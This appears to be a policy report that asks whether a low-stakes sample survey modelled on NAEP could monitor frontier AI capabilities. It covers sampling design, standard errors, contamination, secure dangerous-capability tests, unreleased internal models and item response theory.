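# Could a low-stakes sample test like NAEP monitor the capabilities of frontier AI?

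## What NAEP is and why it might suit AI

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), or the Nation's Report Card, is a federal survey of what American pupils know and can do in subjects such as reading, mathematics, science and civics. It began in 1969. Testers give it to a sample of pupils and publish results for the country and for large groups within it, but not for individual pupils or schools. It is not yet clear whether a government could measure frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in the same way. NAEP's safeguards (low stakes, secret questions and an independent board) may carry over better than its sampling of test takers, though this has not been tested. The United States has millions of pupils, whom hardly anyone prepares for the survey, while only a handful of rich companies build frontier models, and they could easily prepare for a test.

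### How NAEP works

Congress requires the survey. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the Department of Education, carries it out, and the National Assessment Governing Board sets policy for it. According to NCES's *About The Nation's Report Card*, the board is independent and bipartisan, and its members include governors, state legislators, school superintendents, teachers, researchers and members of the public.

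Pupils take the main assessment in grades 4, 8 and 12, at roughly ages 9, 13 and 17. NAEP reports results for the nation, the states and selected urban districts, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *The Nation's Report Card*. State results have lately covered only reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, though City Journal reported that the board has decided to add more. A separate long-term trend test, with questions that have changed little over several decades, has tracked reading and mathematics since the 1970s.

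The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) describes how NAEP chooses its sample. Statisticians select geographical areas, then schools within those areas, then pupils within those schools. For one subject in one grade, a state-level assessment tests roughly 150,000 pupils in 3,300 schools, enough for separate estimates for each state and for large urban districts. A national assessment, which yields no state results, needs only about 10,000 pupils in 200 schools. Over a typical four years, NAEP runs about ten state-level assessments and twelve national ones, testing some 1.6 million pupils in total. The state-level sample is fifteen times larger because people want separate figures for more groups, and the size of the country has little to do with it.

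Each pupil answers only a small set of questions. NAEP's designers originally kept sessions to an hour or less, partly because participation was voluntary and partly because tired pupils would distort the results. For the latest long-term trend test, NCES told schools in *NAEP 2025 Appendix D 2025 Communications and Recruitment Materials* to expect about 90 minutes, including instructions and survey questions. That is still too little time to score any one child precisely, which is one reason, along with policy, that NAEP does not report pupil scores. Analysts instead combine a pupil's answers with information about similar pupils to estimate a range of likely abilities, then draw several random values from that range, called "plausible values". They use these only to calculate averages and percentages for groups.

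NAEP reports results for populations. A typical result, cited in an opinion piece in The Hill, is that 44 percent of white eighth-graders and 14 percent of Black eighth-graders were proficient in mathematics in 2019. Nobody can look up which pupils were proficient, and no school's rating depends on the results.

### Surveys, examinations and accountability tests

Tests that look alike can serve different purposes. NAEP surveys a population, while the SAT, which American students take for college entrance, examines individuals. Each candidate's SAT score has to be reliable enough to use in an admissions decision, so every candidate takes a long test and has good reason to prepare for it. An accountability test is used to judge an institution by the results of the people in it. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, for example, state test results determined whether a public school had made "adequate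 yearly progress".

All of these have counterparts in AI. A government gives an examination when it tests one model before release to decide whether it is safe to sell. It gives an accountability test when it checks whether a company's products meet a legal standard. A survey would estimate what frontier models can do this year, how much that has changed since last year, and in which fields they are improving fastest.

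An examiner needs each model to answer enough questions for a firm verdict on that model. A surveyor does not, and can spend the saved effort on wider coverage or on slower, more elaborate tasks. According to the National Academies, because NAEP does not have to score individual pupils, it can include extended problem solving and hands-on science experiments that most testing programs avoid. A survey that decides nothing about a company also gives the company less reason to game it, though the existing market in AI test scores suggests that some reason would remain.

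### Benchmarks and the companies that report them

AI researchers already have many tests, which they call benchmarks. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks, such as the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers compare a model's score, often the percentage correct, with other models' scores on the same tasks. Chatbot Arena instead has users compare the answers of two models and ranks the models by their votes.

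Developers run many of these tests on their own models and publish the scores. In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, a paper for the think tank Institute for Progress, Krier and Wang observe that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all report their results prominently. Executives of large companies cite the Chatbot Arena rankings, which Krier and Wang say influence millions in trading volume. Chatbot Arena is therefore not a low-stakes test, even though no law rewards a high ranking.

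Krier and Wang also point out that once a benchmark becomes popular, the capability it measures improves. When FrontierMath appeared in 2024, no model scored above 2 percent. A few months later the best model reached 25 percent, and newer models have long since passed that. People who want to speed up research want a benchmark to have this effect, but it makes progress harder to monitor. A rising score may mean that models have become better at mathematics, that developers have targeted the benchmark, or both. NAEP's designers wanted to monitor progress and did not intend the test to influence what any state teaches.

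Selective reporting is another problem. Pressure to publish good news leads researchers to leave out failures and to compare new systems with outdated ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside testers whom companies select. This is overstated, because British and American government bodies also test models, but a reader of a typical product announcement has little else to go on.

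Even an honestly reported score may mean little to a legislator. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, gives an example in *From PISA to AI*. OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, but the OECD says no one really knows whether that makes it ready for use throughout the economy. Governments therefore have two reasons to want their own figures. They need numbers that the companies have not chosen, and they need numbers they can use in decisions about jobs, schools or security.

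A government test would not automatically supply the second kind. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials reveal little about how systems perform in the real world. That criticism applies whoever runs the test. In an independent test, the company no longer chooses the questions or reports the answers, but that alone does not improve the questions.

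### Earlier proposals for government measurement

The idea that governments should do some of this measuring predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) observed that AI kept taking governments by surprise. Face recognition and deepfakes had spread before officials had any way to scrutinise them, although researchers had worked on the underlying technology for more than a decade. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly consulted experts as the need arose. Whittlestone (then at Cambridge) and Clark (at Anthropic, now a frontier developer) thought this was too haphazard and too slow.

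Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement (gathering information that reduces uncertainty) from monitoring (repeating the measurement to detect changes). Their main precedent was a periodic audit by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect such information continuously about systems in use, and to track research regularly through benchmarks, publication counts and the computing power behind new systems. Governments would set the objectives and keep control of the core data, but could contract out some of the work.

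The two also warned that a government could create a measurement body whose figures decision-makers couldn't use. They recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need, such as competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems or counts of AI adoption by sector. If governments did nothing, they predicted, companies would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. That forecast has held up fairly well, given how much of the public record now consists of scores that developers report about themselves.

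Unlike NAEP, Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would deliberately raise the stakes. They wanted governments to publish rankings of deployed systems, by fairness for example, so that companies would compete for the top places and hesitate to release harmful products. The rankings might improve the products, but they would also give developers a reason to tune their products to the rankings. The proposal did not ask for privileged access to companies, and officials would examine what an ordinary customer could buy. Such a survey would be simple to start, but it would miss any model that a developer had built and not yet released.

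Since then Britain has set up the AI Security Institute, which has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and first described the trends publicly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, NIST now houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026). In November CAISSI released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

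Much government testing of AI stays out of public view, and this is its sharpest contrast with NAEP. Before its trends report, the AI Security Institute shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a writer who helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST urged the center to publish a public tier of evaluations beside the classified ones. A survey modelled on NAEP could fill that tier, since a group-level trend line need not reveal how to misuse a particular model.

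Nobody appears to have proposed a NAEP for AI by name, so this report examines an analogy. The closest named idea is "a PISA for AI", the OECD's phrase for the set of assessments it hopes to make possible. PISA's designers originally patterned it after NAEP. So far, the OECD has produced the AI Capability Indicators of June 2025, which are nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, creativity and problem solving, not a test that models take. A group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists worked with the OECD to link existing benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 researchers then reviewed the work.

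The indicators make scores easier for outsiders to understand. They do less to change who produces the scores, because they rely on existing benchmarks. Keeping up with new systems is also hard. The OECD spent five years developing the indicators, and the first ratings covered only systems released by the end of 2024, which left out the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

### Four features to test

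NAEP has four features that a government might borrow for AI. None depends on the others, so a government could adopt only some of them.

1. NAEP samples its test takers. A few thousand schools stand in for all the schools in the country, which saves money and spares most pupils the trouble. With only a few frontier developers, a government could simply test all of them, and it is not obvious what a sample would add.
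2. NAEP carries low stakes, and federal law bars rewards and sanctions based on its results. A similar law could stop a government from punishing a developer for a poor score, but could not stop customers and investors from reading the results.
3. NAEP keeps its items secure. NCES uses most questions in more than one year without revision, which works only if schools have not seen them in advance. The equivalent danger in AI is contamination, the presence of test questions in the data on which a developer trains a model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* guards against it by running volunteers' models on data that NIST holds back. The program started in July 2026 with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it has shown the method at work only on a narrow front.
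4. NAEP has independent governance. The law prescribes the mix of people on its board, from governors and teachers to testing experts and parents, and they settle what the test covers through a long search for consensus. An AI board would need members who understand frontier models, and many of the people who do are on the developers' payrolls.

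## Choosing what to sample when there are only a few developers

NAEP samples from about 12 million pupils in some 154,000 schools, according to NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026 Part A Supporting Statement* (2025). By testing a small share of them, it can estimate an average to within a couple of points on a 500-point scale. A government that wanted to survey frontier AI would have perhaps six developers to test. Leaving one out would save little and could spoil the result, so the government would have to test every developer and sample something else, mainly tasks.

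### How NAEP draws its sample

NAEP draws its sample of public schools from the Common Core of Data, a directory that NCES compiles every school year. According to NCES's *NAEP Assessment Sample Design*, staff also contact some of the sampled areas to find schools that have opened since the directory was compiled. The list of private schools comes from a Census Bureau mail survey.

In years when NAEP reports only national results, statisticians first combine counties into about 1,000 areas and draw 50 to 100 of them, so that testing staff work in fewer places. In years with state results, they skip this step. They group the schools in each state by location, minority enrolment, local income and past test scores, so that the sample doesn't end up, by chance, with too many schools from rich suburbs. Then they select about 100 schools per state and about 50 pupils from each school's roster,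 half for mathematics and half for reading.

Large schools are more likely to be selected, as NCES's *Sample Design for the 2022 State Assessment* explains. A school with 500 fourth-graders is five times as likely to enter the sample as a school with 100. Staff take 50 pupils from either one, so once both schools are selected, each pupil in the large school is a fifth as likely to be picked. The two effects cancel out, so pupils in both schools have about the same overall chance of being picked.

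The chances of selection are never exactly equal, so analysts give each pupil a weight of one divided by that pupil's chance. A pupil who had a 1 in 40 chance stands for 40 pupils. According to NCES's *NAEP Assessment Weighting Procedures*, analysts also raise the weights of participating schools and pupils to make up for similar ones that did not take part, trim very large weights, and adjust the totals to match known pupil counts.

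Suppose NAEP tests 2,500 pupils in a state where scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 35 points. If statisticians drew each pupil separately from the whole state, the standard error of the average would be 35/√2,500, or 0.7 points. But the pupils come in groups of 25 from 100 schools, and pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so the 25th pupil from a school adds less information than the first.

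Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. Leslie Kish's formula for it is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the correlation between schoolmates' scores. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, cites this formula in discussing AI tests. With 25 pupils per school and a correlation of about 0.06, the design effect is 2.5. The standard error becomes 35 × √(2.5/2,500), or about 1.1 points. The 2,500 pupils give the same precision as 1,000 drawn separately, which is still enough to estimate the state's average to within about 2.2 points with 95 percent confidence.

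This calculation does not depend on the size of the state. *2026 Sampling Memo* (Lieber, 2025) sets the same target of 4,100 fourth-graders for California, which has 416,076, and for Wyoming, which has 6,846. (A sample that covers more than half of a small state's students is somewhat more precise than the formula suggests.) Where there are even fewer students, NAEP partly or wholly stops sampling. It includes every school in the District of Columbia that has an eighth grade, and every fourth- and eighth-grader in Defense Department schools.

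### Repeating the exercise with six developers

Suppose six developers each enter their best model, and the models would get 82, 78, 74, 70, 62 and 54 percent of the tasks right (invented numbers), for a true average of 70. A government that tests only three developers, chosen at random, could draw any of 20 samples, with averages from 62 to 78. It would save only three tests, and the standard error would be 4.3 points, four times that of the state in the NAEP example, even though the sample covers half of the population.

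Ten of the 20 possible samples leave out the developer that scored 82. Testing five developers instead of three would still miss that developer one time in six. These errors always understate the frontier's capabilities, because the best model in a sample can be worse than the best model overall but never better. If the government sampled the leader one year and missed it the next, its figures would show a decline that hadn't happened.

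NAEP's weights could not correct for a sample that missed the leading developer. They work for schools because an untested suburban school resembles many tested ones. However much weight the government gave the runner-up, the highest score in the sample would still be 78.

A more serious problem is that the two surveys measure different quantities. NAEP estimates averages and distributions, such as the share of pupils who reach a given level, because legislators want to know how pupils in general are doing rather than how well the best pupil does. Monitoring the frontier mostly means tracking the highest capability of any model, since one model that can find serious flaws in banking software is a concern even if five others can't.

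An average could even mislead. If a seventh developer joined the survey with a score of 42, the average would fall from 70 to 66, even though no model had become worse and the best still scored 82. An average weighted by number of users would be more informative because it would describe the AI that people typically use. But the government could also calculate that from a full set of results.

If the test includes every developer, a single refusal could prevent results from being reported. NAEP cannot report results if fewer than 85 percent of the sampled schools take part, according to NCES. With six developers, one refusal would lower participation to 83 percent.

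The government would also have to decide which developers to include in the survey. Enrolment records show who is a fourth-grader, but a developer counts as a frontier developer because its models are highly capable, which is what the test is meant to measure. The government could give a short test to a wider group of developers, then give the full test to any that scored near the top.

### Whether a developer resembles a pupil, a school or a state

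NAEP publishes results by name for states and large urban districts but not for pupils or schools, so whether it would name a developer would depend on which of these a developer most resembles.

The pupil is the most obvious match for a model, because both sit the test. NAEP withholds pupils' scores because each pupil takes only a short test and because federal law forbids the assessment to disclose personally identifiable information. Neither reason applies well to AI, since a model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired and a company's scores are not personal information. A company can claim commercial confidentiality, but that is a better argument for hiding how it built a model than for hiding how well a product on public sale performs.

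There is a better case for treating a developer as a school. A developer trains its models much as a school teaches its pupils, and it decides how hard to prepare them for a test. NAEP could not report results for most schools, since it tests only about 25 pupils per subject in each one, and NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results* requires at least 62 for any group. Even if the samples were larger, principals who knew that their school's score would be published would start preparing pupils for the test, and developers would have the same motive and much more money. If gaming is the main danger, a developer should be treated as a school.

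The case for the state or district rests on precision and public importance. NAEP currently names 26 urban districts, and some are not very large. Atlanta, for example, has only 27 schools with an eighth grade, and NAEP includes them all. A district's result is precise enough to report on its own, and so is a model's if the model has answered enough tasks. A district is also accountable to the public for all its schools, as a developer might be for all its models. Residents want to know how their district is doing, and businesses want to know the same about a developer they depend on.

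For measurement, the school district is the closest NAEP counterpart to an AI developer, because districts are few, well known and individually important. The incentives match less well. Atlanta's schools do not sell anything on the strength of their NAEP scores and could not raise those scores within a month by spending more, whereas a developer might well do both.

### Why leaving out the names would not hide the developers

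A government might try to avoid the problem by publishing only group results, as NAEP does for pupils. But this would protect hardly any developers if there were only six of them, even though it protects all 12 million pupils.

If the government published only the average of the six invented scores, 70, the developer that scored 82 could multiply 70 by six, subtract its own score, and learn that its five rivals averaged 67.6. Two developers that shared their scores could work out the average of the other four. Publishing results by category would reveal even more. In a category with two members, such as developers from one country or those that let anyone download their models, each could work out the other's score exactly. NAEP's minimum of 62 pupils per group prevents this, but no category of frontier developers would have nearly that many members.

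Outsiders can do similar arithmetic, because developers announce their releases. Suppose the average rises from 70 to 72 between spring and autumn, and only one of the six developers released a new model in that time. The other five scores should have changed little, so the new model must have scored about 12 points more than the old one. Publishing only the highest score would also reveal whose model it was if the score jumped just after a big launch. If the developers were given labels such as "Developer C", readers could identify them by comparing the order of the scores with public benchmark rankings.

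The government could hide that 12-point gain by adding random noise to the figures, but the noise would have to blur the average by well over two points, which would also hide the progress that the survey was meant to track. Whether official reports should name developers is a separate decision, but the government should not promise them anonymity that it cannot deliver.

### What a government could still sample

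A survey that includes every developer would still have to sample other things, above all tasks. No test can contain every programming problem or every question in biology. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the larger set of similar questions. A government would usually care about accuracy across the larger set, so it would have to treat the tasks in its test as a sample from that set.

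Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a model's score. If a model gets 70 percent of 400 independent tasks right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points, so its accuracy on all such tasks probably lies between about 65.5 and 74.5 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With only 50 tasks, perhaps because each takes a day, the standard error is 6.5 points. That figure is only a rough guide because, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the usual formula becomes unreliable below a few hundred questions.

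Comparisons between models are more precise if the models answer the same tasks. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.3 points, the standard error of the gap between them is 3.2 points when the models answer different tasks. It falls to 2.3 points when they answer the same tasks and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. This is a reason for caution about matrix sampling, in which each test taker answers only part of the item pool, because two models may then answer different tasks.

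The maximum score tends to be too high because the model that earned it has probably had some luck. If six equally good models each answered a separate set of 400 tasks, the top score would be about 2.9 points too high on average. Testing the top-scoring model again on new tasks would remove most of this error.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the same adjustment multiplied the standard error by 1.88. NAEP has the same kind of design effect because it tests groups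 of pupils who attend the same school. If the government's 400 tasks came in 40 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error would be 4.4 points instead of 2.3.

Repeated runs add even less. AI models give varying answers to the same question, so it is worth asking more than once. But a tester who treated ten runs on 400 tasks as 4,000 separate tasks would report a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small, because repetition averages out the model's inconsistency but does not reduce the error that comes from which tasks were chosen. In Miller's example, where tasks are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs cut the variance by a third compared with one, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

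Repeating runs also shows how consistent a model is. NIST's summary of the Keller report describes two sets of questions, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent. The models' answers were more consistent from run to run on the table questions, a difference the average alone does not show.

The gap between what a model can do once and what it does consistently can be large, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models from several developers, including Google, where the researchers work, on 544 prompts that most people find simple. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right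 on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries at every version in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These figures do not show how reliable the models are at everyday work. Kelly and colleagues started from prompts that at least one of five models had already failed, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to a human. A random sample of easy tasks would almost certainly have given higher scores. The test does show that a model's score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. A government worried about hackers should count a task as solved if the model manages it once in several tries, because a hacker can keep trying. An employer considering a model for payroll needs to know how often it gets the task right every time. Princeton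 researchers made a related point in a comment to NIST, where they drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models to argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

Tools also affect what to sample, because many models now work inside a scaffold, the software that lets them search, run programs and recover from mistakes. A good scaffold can raise the score considerably, so for such tests the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and scaffold together as the test taker. A random selection of common tool settings would show the performance that ordinary users get. To find a model's best performance, the government would have to look for the best setting, and this requires elicitation (the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out a model's full performance) rather than sampling.

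The government could use sampling more conventionally to choose model versions and test dates. A developer may sell several sizes of model and update them often. The government could always test the most capable version and pick a few of the others at random, much as NAEP includes every eighth-grade school in the District of Columbia but not every pupil. It could also spread testing over the year. If it tested only in January, a developer that released its models each February would always appear almost a year behind.

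### Models that are missing from the list

NAEP can only sample schools that are on its list, so NCES looks for new ones to add. The obvious list for AI, publicly available models, leaves out some of the most capable. In August 2026, an Anthropic risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" stronger than Claude Mythos 5, the company's top public model at the time, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased model to work out an approach to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

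A margin of error does not account for unreleased models left out of the sample. If the best public model scores 82 and an unreleased one would score 90, adding more tasks only brings the government's estimate closer to 82.

The gap may also widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed what developers would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected developers to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought developers would train a powerful model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, but the debates Mills describes suggest the same thing.

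A government cannot easily fill in the list by itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need to know what internal systems exist in order to oversee them, but only oversight could make companies tell them. It is also unclear what should count as a model. A developer may have many half-trained versions at once, and it can label a system research even if its staff use it every day. A workable rule might be to include any model that employees use for ordinary work, whatever the company calls it.

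*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish how their internal models differ from their public ones, along with scores on a few benchmarks. It argues that this would be a small burden, because developers already run such tests for their releases, and Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it. The companies would still be reporting their own scores, with the same weaknesses as a product announcement, but the government would at least learn which models its list lacked. Until it could test those models itself, it should describe its results as covering publicly available AI and treat the highest score as a minimum for what the developers can do.

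## Writing the test and dividing it among test takers

A government that tests every frontier developer still has to decide what to ask and how many of the questions each model should answer. It could choose and check questions mostly as NAEP does, though it would have to work faster and keep some subjects secret. NAEP's method of dividing the questions among pupils would not work for AI, because it depends on having thousands of test takers.

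### How NAEP turns a subject into a test

Each NAEP subject has a framework, a public document describing what the test covers and in what proportions, without revealing any questions. A mathematics framework might reserve 30 percent of the questions for algebra and 15 percent for measurement. States and localities largely control education in the United States, and the National Academies explain that many people would see a federal test as an intrusion if it seemed to dictate what schools teach. This is one reason the Governing Board seeks wide agreement on each framework and lets participating states review the framework and the test materials.

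Specialists then write the items (individual questions and tasks). The reviewers include a test development committee for each subject, state officials who meet to go through the items, a committee on design and analysis, and a panel that studies whether the tests measure what they should.

NAEP also tries out new items on pupils before counting them in published results. A trial shows how hard an item is and whether it works. If the strongest pupils get an item wrong as often as the weakest, the wording is probably misleading or the answer key is wrong. Test developers repair or drop such items and group the rest into blocks, sets that a pupil can finish in a fixed time.

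### Who would agree on a framework for AI

At present, whoever builds an AI benchmark decides what goes into it. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out government and real estate because they wanted to track frontier models in the fields where those models will have the most impact. They think rival benchmarks are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy.

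The better choice depends on who will use the results. A labour ministry would want fields weighted by employment, and a defence ministry would care more about chips and cybersecurity than about real estate. A national survey has to serve both, so a committee should set the weights in public before anyone sees the scores.

The weights can also decide which company comes first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. A framework that gave software engineering enough weight would put Fable first overall. A committee would want developers' advice because they know a great deal about what models can do, but each developer would gain from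 a framework that favours its own strengths.

The committee could include employers, unions, scientists, teachers, security officials and state governments. A first framework might cover software, mathematics, the sciences, office work and defensive cybersecurity. It makes more sense to include some long tasks, which would take a skilled person a day or more, in every domain than to list them as a separate domain, as is sometimes done, because biologists, like programmers, do both short and long tasks.

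NAEP's frameworks generally stay in force for at least ten years. An AI framework could last that long only if it described kinds of work without specifying how hard the tasks should be. "Analysing data and presenting the results" will probably still be a recognisable kind of work in 2036, but the tasks that test it will need replacing much sooner. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from a set of workplace tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

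American officials have so far put more work into tailored tests than into a shared one. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. That suits a hospital choosing software for its clinics, but it would not produce a national trend, because organisations using the method would end up with different tests.

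### Subjects whose questions must stay secret

NAEP releases some of its retired items so that parents can see what a reading score means. A government could do the same with a spreadsheet task, but not with a task such as making a virus more transmissible or breaking into a power company's network, because the task and its marking guide might help an attacker. For these capabilities, the public framework could include little more than which domains the government tests and roughly how many tasks it uses. Reviewers with security clearance would have to check the items, and outsiders would have to trust their judgment that the questions were sensible.

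Dangerous capabilities need a separate test for other reasons too. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that scores zero may be unable to do the tasks or may only be refusing them. To tell which, testers may need a version of the model without its safeguards, and for a closed model, only the developer can supply one. An average over many tasks is informative in general subjects but can mislead when the tasks are dangerous. If a model failed 49 of 50 biological weapons tasks but completed the most dangerous one, a score of 2 percent would be falsely reassuring.

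Cybersecurity belongs partly in both tests. Tasks that involve finding and repairing faults in practice programs could go in the public test, while attacks on realistic networks would stay in the closed one. The government could still publish some results from the closed test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. An official can use that figure without seeing the tasks behind it.

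### How NAEP divides the items among pupils

If a framework requires 150 items and each takes two minutes, a pupil would need five hours to answer them all. NAEP avoids this with matrix sampling, in which each pupil answers only some of the items and the pupils together cover the whole pool.

In a simplified version, the test developers divide the 150 items into ten blocks of 15 and give each pupil two blocks, which takes an hour. Ten blocks make 45 different pairs. If 50 pupils take each pair, the test needs 2,250 pupils. Each block is in nine of the pairs, so 9 × 50 = 450 pupils answer every item. For an item that 60 percent of pupils get right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/450), or about 2.3 percentage points. (The true figure would be slightly higher, because some of the pupils attend the same schools.)

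Matrix sampling gives a more precise national average than giving the whole test to 450 pupils would. Both methods produce 67,500 answers, but 2,250 pupils represent the country better than 450. Testers also use every possible pair of blocks, so for any two items in different blocks, 50 pupils have answered both. This lets analysts check whether pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry.

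### Putting different questions on one scale

Matrix sampling makes scoring harder. A pupil who gets 18 of 30 items right on two hard blocks may know more than one who gets 21 right on two easy blocks. NCES therefore uses item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place pupils' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. For short written answers that are either right or wrong, it uses a model with two parameters for each item. In its simplest form the model is:

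P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a pupil answers the item correctly, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The pupil's ability is θ (theta), on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty is b, on the same scale, so a pupil whose ability equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

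For a pupil with an ability of 1 and an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the exponent is −1.5 × (1 − 0) = −1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is 0.223, P is 1/1.223, or 0.82. A pupil with an ability of −1 would have a probability of only 0.18. If the item's discrimination were 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and a right answer would be much weaker evidence of higher ability.

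The version in NCES's *The Two-Parameter Logistic Model* also multiplies a by 1.7, a convention that changes the units of a. The same three inputs would then give 0.93 instead of 0.82. For multiple-choice items, NAEP's *Item Scaling Models* adds a third parameter to allow for guessing. If even the weakest pupils have a 25 percent chance of picking the right answer, the first pupil's probability rises from 0.82 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.82, or about 0.86.

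Nobody knows θ, a or b in advance, so analysts look for the values that best fit all the pupils' answers. With 450 answers per item, they can estimate a and b fairly well. Each pupil's θ is much less certain because it is estimated from only 30 answers. With typical items, its standard error might be 0.4, or 14 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 35.

### Why plausible values are not scores

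NAEP doesn't need to measure any one pupil's ability, but errors of that size can still distort group results. Suppose a pupil must have an ability of at least 1.5 to count as advanced. If abilities follow a bell curve, 6.7 percent of pupils qualify. If analysts estimated each pupil's ability from the answers alone, with a standard error of 0.4, they would count about 8.2 percent as advanced, because the errors spread the estimates out. If they instead pulled each estimate toward the average to allow for the error, they would count only about 5.3 percent.

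Plausible values, which are random draws from each pupil's range of likely abilities, solve this problem. Analysts first estimate the items' difficulty and discrimination from everyone's answers. They then estimate how ability varies with pupils' characteristics, such as region or the language spoken at home.

Suppose pupils who share one girl's characteristics have an average ability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and her answers give an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4. Analysts weight the two estimates by their precision and get a distribution centred on 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.37. They draw five values at random from it, perhaps 0.55, 0.81, 0.97, 1.10 and 1.38. After doing this for every pupil, they calculate the national result once with everybody's first value, again with everybody's second, and so on, then average the five results. The random draws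 restore the right amount of spread, so the share of advanced pupils comes out at about 6.7 percent. The differences between the five results show how much uncertainty the short tests have added.

None of those five values would be a fair score for the pupil. The difference between 0.55 and 1.38 is due to chance alone. A classmate who gave the same answers, but whose group averaged −0.5, would also have a range centred on 0.75 instead of 0.92. An examiner could not defend marking two identical papers differently because of the pupils' backgrounds.

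The method would be just as unfair to AI developers. The obvious characteristic to use for a model is the company that made it. A strong model from a company with a weak record would then get a lower estimate than an established company's model that gave the same answers.

### The same design with six models

If six models each took two of the ten blocks, they would give 180 answers to 150 items, or 1.2 answers per item. Eight of the blocks would go to one model each, and two blocks would go to two. No one can judge an item's difficulty from one or two answers, as the standard errors for an item with a 60 percent success rate show:

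| Design | Answers per item | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250 pupils, two blocks each | 450 | 2.3 |
| 6 models, two blocks each | 1.2 | 45 |
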